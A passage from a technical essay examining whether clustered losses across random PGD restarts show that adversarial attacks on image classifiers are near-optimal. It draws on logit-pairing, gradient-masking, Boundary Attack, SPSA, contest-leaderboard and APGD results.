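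Comparing slopes works because of how the example was built, and on a real network the steeper side might not be the higher one. A less specialized attack keeps the best result, redraws the starting value of one randomly chosen pixel, runs PGD again and accepts the outcome only if the loss has risen. In the example, this attack would take about 10,000 runs on average to reach the maximum.

#### Why clustering is common in large problems

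Losses can cluster even if the pixels do not contribute to the loss independently, as they do in the example but not in a real network. Random starts make the pixels' starting values independent for any network. If changing one pixel's starting value never changes the final loss by more than c, then the chance that a restart ends at least t above the average is at most exp(−2t²/(784c²)), by McDiarmid's inequality. With c = 0.004, as in the example, the chance of ending 0.3 above the average is less than one in a million.

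If each pixel's starting value has only a small influence on the final loss, losses cluster simply because there are many pixels. The clustering is then no evidence of how high the best maximum is. A real network may not meet this condition, because changing one pixel's starting value could send the whole run into a different basin. The example therefore shows only that losses can cluster for this reason, and finding out how often they do requires tests on other networks and with stronger attacks.

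The same pattern is well known in combinatorial optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. *Iterated Local Search*, by Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, reviews experimental evidence and general arguments for it. As these problems grow, the solutions that local search finds stay, on average, a fixed percentage worse than the optimum, while the spread around this average shrinks towards zero. Many much better solutions exist, but random restarts become less likely to reach them as the problem grows. Lourenço and colleagues recommend altering a good solution and searching again from there, as in the attack that redraws one pixel at a time.

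The constructed example scales in the same way. Its restarts reach 80% of the maximum regardless of the number of input values, but their relative spread is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The spread falls from 0.9% of the mean at 784 input values to 0.45% at 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Mądry and colleagues found tighter clusters on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Many differences between the networks could explain that, but the larger input alone might produce it without PGD getting any closer to the maximum.

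### Spin glasses, where clustered results are near-optimal

Clustering would be much better evidence if a theorem showed that all local maxima have losses close to the highest one's. Researchers have proved something like this for a simplified model of training, which minimizes loss over the network's weights. Their result is relevant to the folk belief about training that Mądry and colleagues compared their clustered losses to.

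The model comes from Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. They write the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along the path, provided that all the units on it are switched on. With H layers of weights, each path contains H of them. The paper then makes several simplifying assumptions:

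- The input values on different paths are independent random numbers, although in a real network one pixel feeds many paths.
- Every path is switched on with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- The network has many redundant weights, so a smaller set of Λ distinct weights, spread evenly over the paths, can stand in for them.
- The average of the squared weights is fixed, which confines the weights to a sphere.

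Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) · w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where the X are independent random numbers and the sum runs over all ordered choices of H weights. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model that physicists use for magnets with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out where its local minima lie. As Λ grows, it becomes overwhelmingly likely that all of them fall in a band between −ΛE₀, the global minimum, and −ΛE∞, where E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H). Above the band, the only flat points left are saddle points with many downward directions, which descent can escape.

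In this model, a single run that reaches a local minimum is already guaranteed to be near-optimal, to within the width of the band. Solving the paper's formula for the number of minima gives that width:

| Layers of weights, H | E∞ | E₀ | Shortfall at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.789 | 1.888 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 11% |

Descent tends to stop at the top of the band, where the loss is highest. Choromanska and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starts on spin glasses with Λ from 25 to 500, and the final values clustered more tightly around −ΛE∞ as Λ grew. Reaching the global minimum from there would take exponentially long, because descent would have to cross barriers that grow with Λ. So even here the restarts cluster around a value short of the optimum, by 11% with ten layers, compared with 20% in the 784-pixel example. The clusters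 look alike in both cases, and only an analysis of the whole landscape can measure the gap.

The authors call some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". To support the model, they trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of several sizes, on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. After rescaling, the losses of larger networks varied less, as the theory predicts. But larger networks could also show less variation for the same reason that larger inputs do in the constructed example. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extends the calculation beyond ReLU and also describes the original link as resting on "very strong assumptions".

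More fundamentally, the model cannot explain why PGD's restarts cluster, because it averages away the switching of units that makes the inner maximization difficult. Each path contains H weights but only one input value. If the paths switch on and off independently of the input, as the model assumes, the output is linear in the pixels and the attacker can solve the problem exactly, as with any linear model.

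Missing the global optimum also matters more in an attack than in training. Choromanska and colleagues argue that the global minimum is not worth seeking in training, because a lower training loss becomes a worse guide to performance on new data as networks grow. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. An attacker has no such reason to settle for a typical result, because a slightly higher maximum may fool the network when a typical one does not.

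### What theorems guarantee about PGD on inputs

Researchers have also proved results about input perturbations themselves. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) analyzed PGD on a network with one hidden layer and random weights, as at the start of training. The network uses softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU, and squared-error loss. Perturbations can have Euclidean length up to ε (an ℓ2 ball), and each step follows the gradient instead of its sign.

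Deng and colleagues' main theorem applies if the network is wide enough and both ε and the step size are small enough. With high probability, PGD then ends near a local maximum on the surface of the ball. The number of steps this takes grows at most with the inverse square of the step size. Inside the ball the gradient never vanishes, so the loss keeps rising until the run reaches the surface. There, the run could stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues prove that such points are never saddle points, and that a run from a random start stays away from those that are minima.

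The required width grows as the number of inputs to the power 5/2. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, that is about 17 million hidden units, times a constant the theorem does not specify. The largest layer in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has 1,024 units.

Reaching a local maximum is a weaker result than reaching a near-optimal one. Every end point in the 784-pixel example is a true local maximum, including the one at 4.70. Deng and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for the claim that local maxima have very similar values, and argue that PGD can therefore be trusted if it reliably finds a local maximum. Their convergence theorem is not independent support for near-optimality, because this argument relies on the clustering itself.

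Their second theorem guarantees that PGD finds the global maximum if ε is below a still smaller threshold. The gradient then points in almost the same direction throughout the ball, and with high probability the surface has only one local maximum. All restarts would therefore end at the same point. Mądry and colleagues found end points at right angles to one another, so this theorem does not explain the clustering in their experiment.

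Training also moves a network away from the conditions of the proof. Deng and colleagues tested a convolutional network on MNIST by starting PGD at points where the loss was lowest and measuring how quickly it escaped. PGD still escaped easily after a few rounds of adversarial training when the inputs were scaled down, but escaping became much harder after many rounds. They therefore call the method trustworthy only "in the initial phase of adversarial training".

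Convergence proofs for adversarial training as a whole do not show that PGD finds near-optimal adversarial examples either. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) measures progress by the loss under whatever attack the training uses, so its result holds even if that attack is weak. Wang and colleagues assume that the attack has found an approximate maximizer.

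Other guarantees of a global maximum rely on conditions that remove the competing maxima. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) treats a convex loss on an ℓ2 ball, where the best perturbation has length ε and points along the gradient at the perturbed image. One can search for it by repeatedly replacing the perturbation with ε times the current gradient direction. The paper's condition for convergence is

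2ε · ‖Hessian‖ / ‖gradient‖ < 1

where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient has length 1 and the Hessian has norm 2, ε must be below 0.25. The procedure converges because each replacement brings any two candidates closer together, which is possible only if they all lead to the same point. Several separate maxima on the surface would rule that out.

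Another approach changes the attacker's objective. *PAD* (2023), a study of malware detection, subtracts a penalty from the loss. If the penalty curves strongly enough, the penalized loss is strongly concave and has a single peak. In this case, the paper bounds the distance between the attack's result and the best perturbation. The guarantee applies to the penalized problem, where the attacker gives up some loss to keep the penalty low.

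*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a guarantee that doesn't require the attacker's problem to be concave. The attacker's objective includes a penalty of λ times a squared distance for moving an input. An earlier guarantee made the problem concave by requiring λ to be larger than half the maximum curvature of the loss, which the paper calls unrealistically large. The new guarantee holds for any positive λ, and its proof uses a covering argument. With enough samples, nearly every input has one close to its best perturbation, and the algorithm can use that sample. But the number of samples needed to cover a space generally grows exponentially with its dimension. Even two values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations on MNIST, the same number that makes random restarts fail in the constructed example.

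## Networks on which the restart evidence misleads

The 784-pixel example is invented, but restarts can also mislead on trained networks. On some networks, restarts around the same image end at very different losses, so a single failed run is poor evidence that the image is safe. On others, every restart fails in the same way, even though a different kind of attack easily finds adversarial examples.

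### Logit pairing and its scattered losses

Before a network assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class. These scores are its logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to make networks robust by adding a penalty on the logits to the training loss. They proposed three versions:

- Clean logit pairing takes two random training images and penalizes the squared difference between their logits.
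- Logit squeezing penalizes the size of the logits themselves.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalizes the difference between the logits of an image and those of an adversarial version of it.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no attacks during training, so they take far less compute than adversarial training. Clean logit pairing seems odd at first because it pairs random images, which usually belong to different classes, and the network needs different logits to tell classes apart. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a comparison, and its high accuracy under attack surprised them. They suspected that it worked by shrinking the logits, which would keep the network from becoming overconfident, and they tried logit squeezing to test this.

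Kannan and colleagues also relied on the universality claim, and their MNIST attack was a single run of 40 steps.

That single run was weak evidence. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with the two penalties that take little compute, because nobody had released the originals, and attacked 1,000 random MNIST test images with ε = 0.3. Their weakest attack used the customary 40 steps of 0.01. The next used 200 steps of about 0.2, and the strongest repeated that attack 10,000 times per image. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of images that withstood one run of the 200-step attack but not 10,000.

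| Training | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs | Survivors of one run that later fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 86% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 87% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 5% |

On the network with logit squeezing, about seven in eight images that withstood one large-step run were still vulnerable, compared with one in twenty on the adversarially trained network. A failed run is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness on the first network than on the second.

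Restarts account for only about half of the drop for logit squeezing. The fall from 70.6% to 39.0% came from more and larger steps. With a step size of 0.2, PGD can cross the whole box in about three steps, so it can jump over small peaks where it would stop with a step size of 0.01.

#### Rare starts that succeed

For the network with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts on single images. On some images, only a few starts end with a loss above 2.30, the level above which a ten-class network is certainly wrong. Mądry and colleagues used histograms of the same design to argue for loss concentration, but here whether the attack succeeds depends on the starting point.

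Runs succeed far more often on some images than on others. The table implies an average success rate of about 74% on the images where at least one of the 10,000 runs succeeded. If every one of these images had that success rate, four runs would have broken nearly all of them. Four are not enough because, as the histograms show, almost every run fails on some images.

A wide axis could hide this scatter, because small logits also compress the loss. Suppose the correct class's logit is only 1 higher than each of the other nine. The network then gives the correct class a probability of 0.23, for a loss of 1.46. Any loss above 2.30 guarantees misclassification, and that difference of 0.84 would hardly be visible on the 160-unit axis of the original histograms.

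#### The same test on other networks

On CIFAR-10, with ε at 16 instead of the usual 8, the network with logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under a 10-step attack. A single run with more and larger steps cut this to 7.0%, and 100 restarts cut it to 1.7%. Under the same attacks, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then 6.7%. Logit squeezing therefore looked much more robust than adversarial training under the 10-step attack, but less robust under the stronger ones.

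Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two penalties that need little computation, though its results also depended on the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 10.0% when the attack used more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts. On MNIST, adding the penalty to full adversarial training appeared to improve accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6% under the default attack. With 10,000 restarts, accuracy was 85.7% with the penalty and 88.0% without it. The difference is 23 images in 1,000, so some of it may be chance.

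An irregular loss surface does not prove that a network is weak, however. Mosbach and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with adversarial logit pairing but otherwise only on clean images. In their plots, its loss has a local maximum at the original image, so a gradient attack starting there could not increase the loss with small steps. Yet this network kept 88.9% accuracy under 10,000 random restarts, slightly more than a network with ordinary adversarial training. They left open whether it is robust or its loss surface is merely hard to search.

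### A network on which extra steps hardly mattered

Restarts can also change the result on an adversarially trained network. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network first on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, then briefly on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD with the usual ε of 8, it kept 57.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for a network trained without the ImageNet stage.

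Increasing the steps to 100 lowered accuracy only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, first author of the logit-pairing study, then tested the network with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

Each run had probably come close to its own local maximum, so someone who varied only the number of steps would have concluded that the attack had converged. But the convergence of a run doesn't show that other starts would do no better. On roughly 4% of the images, at least one of the new starts ended at a point that fooled the network.

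The size of this effect is uncertain because Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, while the 57.2% seems to be for all 10,000. At about 55% accuracy, the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points, so restarts may have lowered accuracy by anything from one point to seven. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the older network's result, although that network had faced only the weaker attack.

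### How a network masks its gradients

In all of these cases, more restarts brought the measured accuracy closer to the true value. Extra restarts do not help when a network masks its gradients, because every run then fails for the same reason. Masked gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

The adversarially trained MNIST network from the restart experiment is a good illustration, because its first layer is simple enough to read. Mądry and colleagues found that it uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these has a single nonzero weight. Each filter therefore takes a pixel value x and computes

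ReLU(αx − β)

for some constants α and β. If αx is below β, the output is zero and stays zero when x changes slightly, so the gradient for that pixel through this filter is also zero.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.5 in all three filters. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so no change to this pixel affects the output. The zero gradient is accurate, and the network is truly robust to such changes. Since most of an MNIST image is black, these filters block many of the changes an attacker could make.

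The same filters make PGD miss some attacks when the limit is on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. With ε = 1.5, the squared changes can total at most 2.25, and raising one black pixel just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25, so the attacker can push eight black pixels over the threshold. PGD does not raise these pixels because the gradient at each one is zero until it crosses the threshold.

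Random starts don't push the black pixels past the threshold either. A random point in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.5 usually lies close to the surface, with the change spread over all 784 pixels, so a typical pixel changes by 1.5/√784, or about 0.05. Even in 100,000 random starts, the largest increase in any single pixel would be about 0.3. Every run would therefore leave the black pixels below the threshold, and the runs would agree only because they all fail in this way.

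### PGD and the Boundary Attack in ℓ2 norm

Experiments on the actual network fit this explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their MNIST network "retains significant resistance" to ℓ2 perturbations, with quite good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. They based this on PGD, which found almost no adversarial examples. Perturbations of that size can change an image so much that people misread the digit, so the result was suspicious in itself.

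Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the published network with several methods that do not need gradients. The most effective in ℓ2 norm was the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the network still gets the image wrong.

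The following accuracies are for ε = 1.5. The iterative gradient attack is a form of PGD.

| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | 13% | 88% |
| The same with numerically estimated gradients | 37% | 88% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| Best ℓ2 attack for each image | 8% | 35% |

On the standard network, the gradient attack did better than the Boundary Attack, as expected, because it uses more information. On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attack failed on more than half of the images that the Boundary Attack broke. The median perturbation size needed was 4.8 for the gradient attack and 1.4 for the Boundary Attack.

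The row for numerically estimated gradients helps identify the cause. This version of the attack changes each pixel slightly and measures how the output responds, instead of using the gradients that the network's software calculates. It did no better, which suggests that those calculations were correct and the loss really is flat around the points where PGD stops. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares the loss surface of this kind of network to a step function. On two example images, a decision-based attack found adversarial examples at right angles to the direction that PGD explored.

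The network was even weaker against attackers who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Schott and colleagues had to change a median of four pixels to fool it and nine to fool the standard network. This also fits the thresholding filters, which block small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few.

In *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe an attack that uses second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes. They report that it lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than existing attacks do. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* cites this work and that of Schott and colleagues as evidence that gradient descent is far from optimal on the MNIST network in norms other than ℓ∞.

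#### What the authors conceded

In the 2019 version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues withdrew the claim of significant ℓ2 resistance. Citing both groups of critics, they wrote that PGD "is in fact overestimating" the network's ℓ2 robustness and that the threshold filters were the likely cause. They also ran the Boundary Attack with 2,000 steps and found the network much more brittle than PGD had indicated. They maintained that it was still more robust in ℓ2 than a standard network. Schott and colleagues found the same, with 35% accuracy for the network and 8% for a standard one when they counted the most effective attack on each image.

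The results rule out near-optimality for PGD in the ℓ2 ball, but this concession does not refute the first-order conjecture, because the Boundary Attack uses no gradients. The restart experiment was also limited to ℓ∞ balls, where *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* reports that first-order attacks on this network still appeared optimal.

They also undermine the claim by Mądry and colleagues that their robustness guarantee "would become even stronger" against attackers who cannot use gradients. On this network, an attack that used only the final decisions succeeded far more often than PGD. An attacker with full access can run the same attack by ignoring the gradients, so robustness to PGD does not protect the network from that attacker either.

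#### Why training against PGD can favour masking

Adversarial training adjusts the network to lower the loss at the points PGD finds. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust or because high losses become harder for PGD to reach.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks appeared more robust under ℓ2 PGD than one trained against ℓ2 attacks. The paper attributes this to masking caused by thresholding that the ℓ∞-trained network had learned. The ℓ2-trained network would have had a lower training loss if it had learned the same thresholding, so it avoided this form of masking even though its training objective favoured it.

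*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a related criticism using a toy problem. It applies adversarial training to two-dimensional data, where the gradient can be drawn at every point, and concludes that the network has learned gradients that are "overfit to the particulars of the PGD attack". This result suggests, but does not establish, that the same thing happens in 784 dimensions.

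### Defences that fail under repaired gradients

Gradient masking was widespread among early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof of robustness. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a form of masking. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

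Many of those defences included an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. For these, Athalye and colleagues ran the operation as usual to get the network's output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. PGD could then make progress again. The original attack had failed because of its gradients, not its search method, so running it from more starting points would have failed in the same way.

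According to Kannan and colleagues, adversarial training with PGD was the only defence of its kind that Athalye and colleagues could not break. This is better evidence that networks trained this way are robust than any number of restarts, because Athalye and colleagues were looking for other ways to attack them. But failing to find adversarial examples does not prove that none exist.

Attacks that never use a network's own gradients can also reveal masking. *SOAR* (2020) proposes a training penalty based on second derivatives of the loss. One variant kept 89.24% accuracy under PGD, close to its accuracy without any attack, but adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered that to 2.86%. Judged by PGD alone, this network might have seemed one of the most robust available.

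The same paper looks for masking by counting the nonzero entries of the gradient, since PGD cannot move a pixel whose gradient is zero. With a second variant of the penalty, which the paper presents as free of masking, the gradient had about as many nonzero entries as it did with adversarial training. The count can reveal when PGD has no gradient to follow, but not whether an existing gradient points in a good direction.

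### SPSA against many restarts

If gradients are unreliable, an attacker can estimate a direction from loss values alone. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a method called SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and compares the loss on either side of the current image x:

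v · ( L(x + cv) − L(x − cv) ) / 2c

Here c is the size of the change to each pixel. A single estimate is very noisy because it changes all the pixels at once, which mixes their effects together. SPSA averages many estimates before each step to reduce this noise. Unlike an exact gradient, each estimate compares points a distance of 2c apart, so SPSA can detect a slope that is invisible at a single point.

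Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA once per image on their MNIST networks. It reduced accuracy to 54.1% with logit squeezing, 44.8% with clean logit pairing and 92.9% with adversarial training, lower in each case than PGD did with the default settings. But one PGD run with 200 large steps reduced accuracy further than SPSA in all three cases, and 10,000 such runs reduced it further still, to 5.0%, 4.1% and 88.0%.

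Computing time alone does not explain the difference. SPSA used 8,192 samples for each of its 200 steps, or about 1.6 million per image. The 10,000 PGD runs needed 2 million gradient computations, a number of the same order of magnitude, though a gradient takes more computation than a loss value. A single PGD run with large steps needed only 200 gradients and still did better than SPSA.

A likely reason is that the networks with logit penalties have many local maxima. Their gradients point uphill, but often towards a nearby maximum that is too low for the attack to succeed. Estimating the gradient differently, as SPSA does, does little to help, whereas a new starting point can lead to a different maximum. SPSA might have done better with restarts, but Mosbach and colleagues did not test this.

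Restarts worked better than attacks without gradients on the networks with logit penalties, but an attack without gradients worked better on the MNIST network in ℓ2 norm. On that MNIST network, numerically estimated gradients left accuracy at 88%, while the Boundary Attack lowered it to 37%. SPSA shares the limitation of estimated gradients, because it can detect a threshold only if its random changes are large enough to cross it.

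### A malware detector that resists only its own attack

Restart histograms can also mislead when the gradients work and the runs make progress. *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018) repeated the loss plots of Mądry and colleagues for networks that detect malicious Windows programs. Each program is represented by a list of 22,761 zeros and ones, each recording whether the program makes a particular call to the operating system. The attacker may add calls but not remove any, so that the program keeps working.

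PGD does not apply directly to inputs made of zeros and ones, so Huang and colleagues used four gradient-based substitutes (dFGSM, rFGSM, BGA and BCA) and trained one network against each. They then started each attack from a single malicious program and from 200 random allowed variations of it, and plotted the final losses on every network.

The networks trained against dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA had losses close to zero under all four attacks. The network trained against BCA had low losses under BCA but higher losses under the other three attacks, which also use gradients. If Huang and colleagues had attacked it only with BCA, the low losses from about 200 starts would have wrongly suggested that the program was safe from disguise.

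The malware result is a closer parallel to the restart experiment than the ℓ2 results are, because every attack is first-order. In both cases, the adversarially trained networks faced the kind of attack used in their training. The malware result shows that agreement among many restarts of one first-order attack need not extend to other first-order attacks.

The result may not carry over directly to PGD, because BCA's search is unusually narrow. BCA changes one feature at a time, so a run with few steps can add only a few of the thousands of available calls, whereas PGD can move every pixel at every step. The histograms also cover only one program, but it does not seem to be an exception, since the BCA-trained network was also the least robust of the four on the test set.

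On the network trained against rFGSM, the rFGSM attack raised the loss during its run. The attack works with fractional values and rounds them to zero or one at the end, but its changes were too small to survive the rounding, so it returned the original program. A histogram of final losses would look the same if the attack had never raised the loss. The other three attacks also failed on this network, so its resistance to them did not depend on the rounding.

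### What scatter and agreement diagnose

Scattered losses are useful evidence about the attack. If some runs pass the misclassification threshold and others do not, the image is certainly vulnerable, and one run is not enough to judge similar images. If no run passes but the losses still vary widely, the highest loss found is probably not the maximum, and more restarts are worth running.

Scatter alone does not measure how robust a network is. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues, 10,000 restarts changed the result for 47 of 1,000 images, and the network still classified 880 correctly. The two networks with logit penalties also showed scatter but classified 50 or fewer correctly, so surviving accuracy distinguishes them from the adversarially trained network.

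Agreement is harder to interpret because it has at least three possible causes:

- PGD reaches a loss near the true maximum from almost every start.
- PGD makes no progress from any start, as on the thresholding network in ℓ2 norm.
- PGD makes progress but stops at a similar, mediocre height each time, as in the 784-pixel example.

Researchers can fairly easily test whether the runs made any progress by checking that the loss rises from the starting point and that the gradient has enough nonzero entries. They can also enlarge the allowed set until it must contain successful adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses a limit of 0.5 per pixel, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. If a network still appears accurate under a gradient attack with that limit, it must be masking its gradients, because no classifier can identify an image's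 original class from a grey square.

The ℓ∞ restarts of Mądry and colleagues pass the first of these checks, so a complete lack of progress does not explain their clusters.

Clustered losses could still be either near-optimal or mediocre, and a histogram looks the same in both cases. Adversarial training makes the two cases harder to tell apart because it lowers the losses PGD reaches, whether or not higher losses exist elsewhere. More restarts of the same attack cannot settle the question unless one finds a higher loss. A better test is to run different attacks on the same networks and within the same ℓ∞ ball, varying how they choose their starting points, steps or objective.

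## Stronger attacks on the networks where restarts agree

Mądry and colleagues made their conjecture about ℓ∞ attacks, and their two public contests tested it on networks trained to resist such attacks. For each contest, the group trained one network with PGD, later released its weights, and ranked attacks by how much they lowered its accuracy. Many of the high-ranking attacks use gradients, as PGD does, but choose their steps, objective or starting points differently. If the conjecture is right, these changes should lower accuracy little further than PGD does with enough restarts.

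### The MNIST contest

When Mądry and colleagues closed the MNIST contest in May 2022, the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard was 88.00%, from Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack of August 2021. PGD had reduced accuracy to 92.52% with one 100-step run and to 89.62% with 50 runs. Restarts therefore lowered accuracy by 2.90 points, and almost four years of later work lowered it by another 1.62.

Even the 1.62 points came mostly from better settings and more computation. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) attacked the same network with ordinary PGD after searching for the best optimizer, step size and loss. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, this attack lowered accuracy to 88.21%, enough for first place at the time.

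| Attack on the MNIST contest network | Accuracy | Net loss of images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run of 100 steps | 92.52% | |
| PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps | 89.62% | 290 |
| The same budget with tuned settings | 89.03% | 59 |
| Tuned PGD, 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps | 88.21% | 82 |
| Best attack in the contest | 88.00% | 21 |

Tuned PGD thus came within 21 images in 10,000 of the best attack submitted. When Gowal and colleagues combined the results of tuned PGD with those of two other attacks, accuracy fell only to 88.18%, so the three attacks broke almost the same images. This is good evidence for the conjecture if "PGD" means the tuned version, which used 1.8 million gradient computations per image. The 50 restarts on the leaderboard used 5,000 per image and missed at least 162 vulnerable images.

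### The CIFAR-10 contest

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the CIFAR-10 contest in the same format. One 20-step PGD run left accuracy at 47.04%, and 10 restarts left it at 45.21%. By August 2018, Tianhang Zheng's Distributionally Adversarial Attack had lowered accuracy to 44.71%. Gowal and colleagues then took first place with 44.03%, and Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) overtook them with 43.99% in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*. Restarts lowered accuracy by 1.83 points, and the later attacks lowered it by a further 1.22.

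On this network, ordinary PGD remained the weaker attack even with far more computation. Gowal and colleagues' tuned version reached 44.51% after 180 runs of 1,000 steps, or 180,000 gradient computations per image. The attack by Tashiro and colleagues reached 43.99% with 20 runs of 160 steps, or 3,200 gradient computations per image. Their untuned attack reached 44.32% with 440 gradient computations per image.

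Another gradient attack therefore succeeded on at least 52 test images that withstood 180 long restarts of PGD, and it used far less computation. This contradicts the argument by Mądry and colleagues that maxima missed by many restarts are hard to find with first-order methods. Such images are rare, however. A random sample of five test images, the number in the original restart experiment, would include one of the 52 less than 3% of the time.

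### Fixed steps and early plateaus

In the restart experiment, each run continued until its loss stopped rising. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that such a plateau can lie well below what a better choice of steps would reach. Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size during the run:

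1. Start with a step of 2ε, which can take a pixel across its whole allowed range.
2. Compute an ordinary PGD step, then move by 75% of that step plus 25% of the previous move. This momentum smooths out changes of direction.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
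4. After each halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The early steps explore the box, and the later ones move toward the most promising local maximum of the loss. On MNIST, the step size can shrink from 0.6 to about 0.002 in a single run, whereas the original attack used 0.01 throughout.

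Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on 1,000 test images per network, including networks by Mądry and colleagues for both datasets. They tried seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and ran each for 1,000 steps. At every step size, fixed-step PGD with momentum levelled off at a lower average cross-entropy than APGD reached. PGD without momentum did considerably worse still on MNIST.

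This comparison is the most direct evidence against treating a plateau as near-optimal, because both attacks maximized the same loss within the same box. It used average losses as the runs progressed, so it does not show that APGD would beat the best of 100,000 restarts on a given image.

The effect on accuracy was larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein ran each attack five times for 100 steps, using cross-entropy. Accuracy on the MNIST network was 90.75% under PGD with its best fixed step size and 89.40% under APGD, which was slightly lower than under the 50 PGD runs on the leaderboard. Adding momentum to PGD accounted for about a third of the difference between PGD and APGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.83% under PGD and 44.56% under APGD, a difference of 27 images.

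### What the attack should maximize

Even with better steps, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy could miss an adversarial example. A misclassified image can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one, so the highest cross-entropy in the whole box could belong to a correctly classified image.

The margin loss, based on Carlini and Wagner's work, removes this mismatch. It is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so apart from ties it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. If the box contains an adversarial example, the highest margin in the box is positive.

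Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but it turns a lead of 2 for the correct class into a lead of 200. The wrong classes then have probabilities around 10⁻⁸⁷, which round to zero in single precision. The gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD stops moving.

Croce and Hein found this problem on a CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% accuracy on clean images. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Just dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Restarts would have agreed perfectly on this network, for the same reason as on other networks with masked gradients.

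Scaling does not explain the clusters in the original experiment. In the panel for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the correct class had a probability of 74% to 82%, far from the level at which the gradient vanishes.

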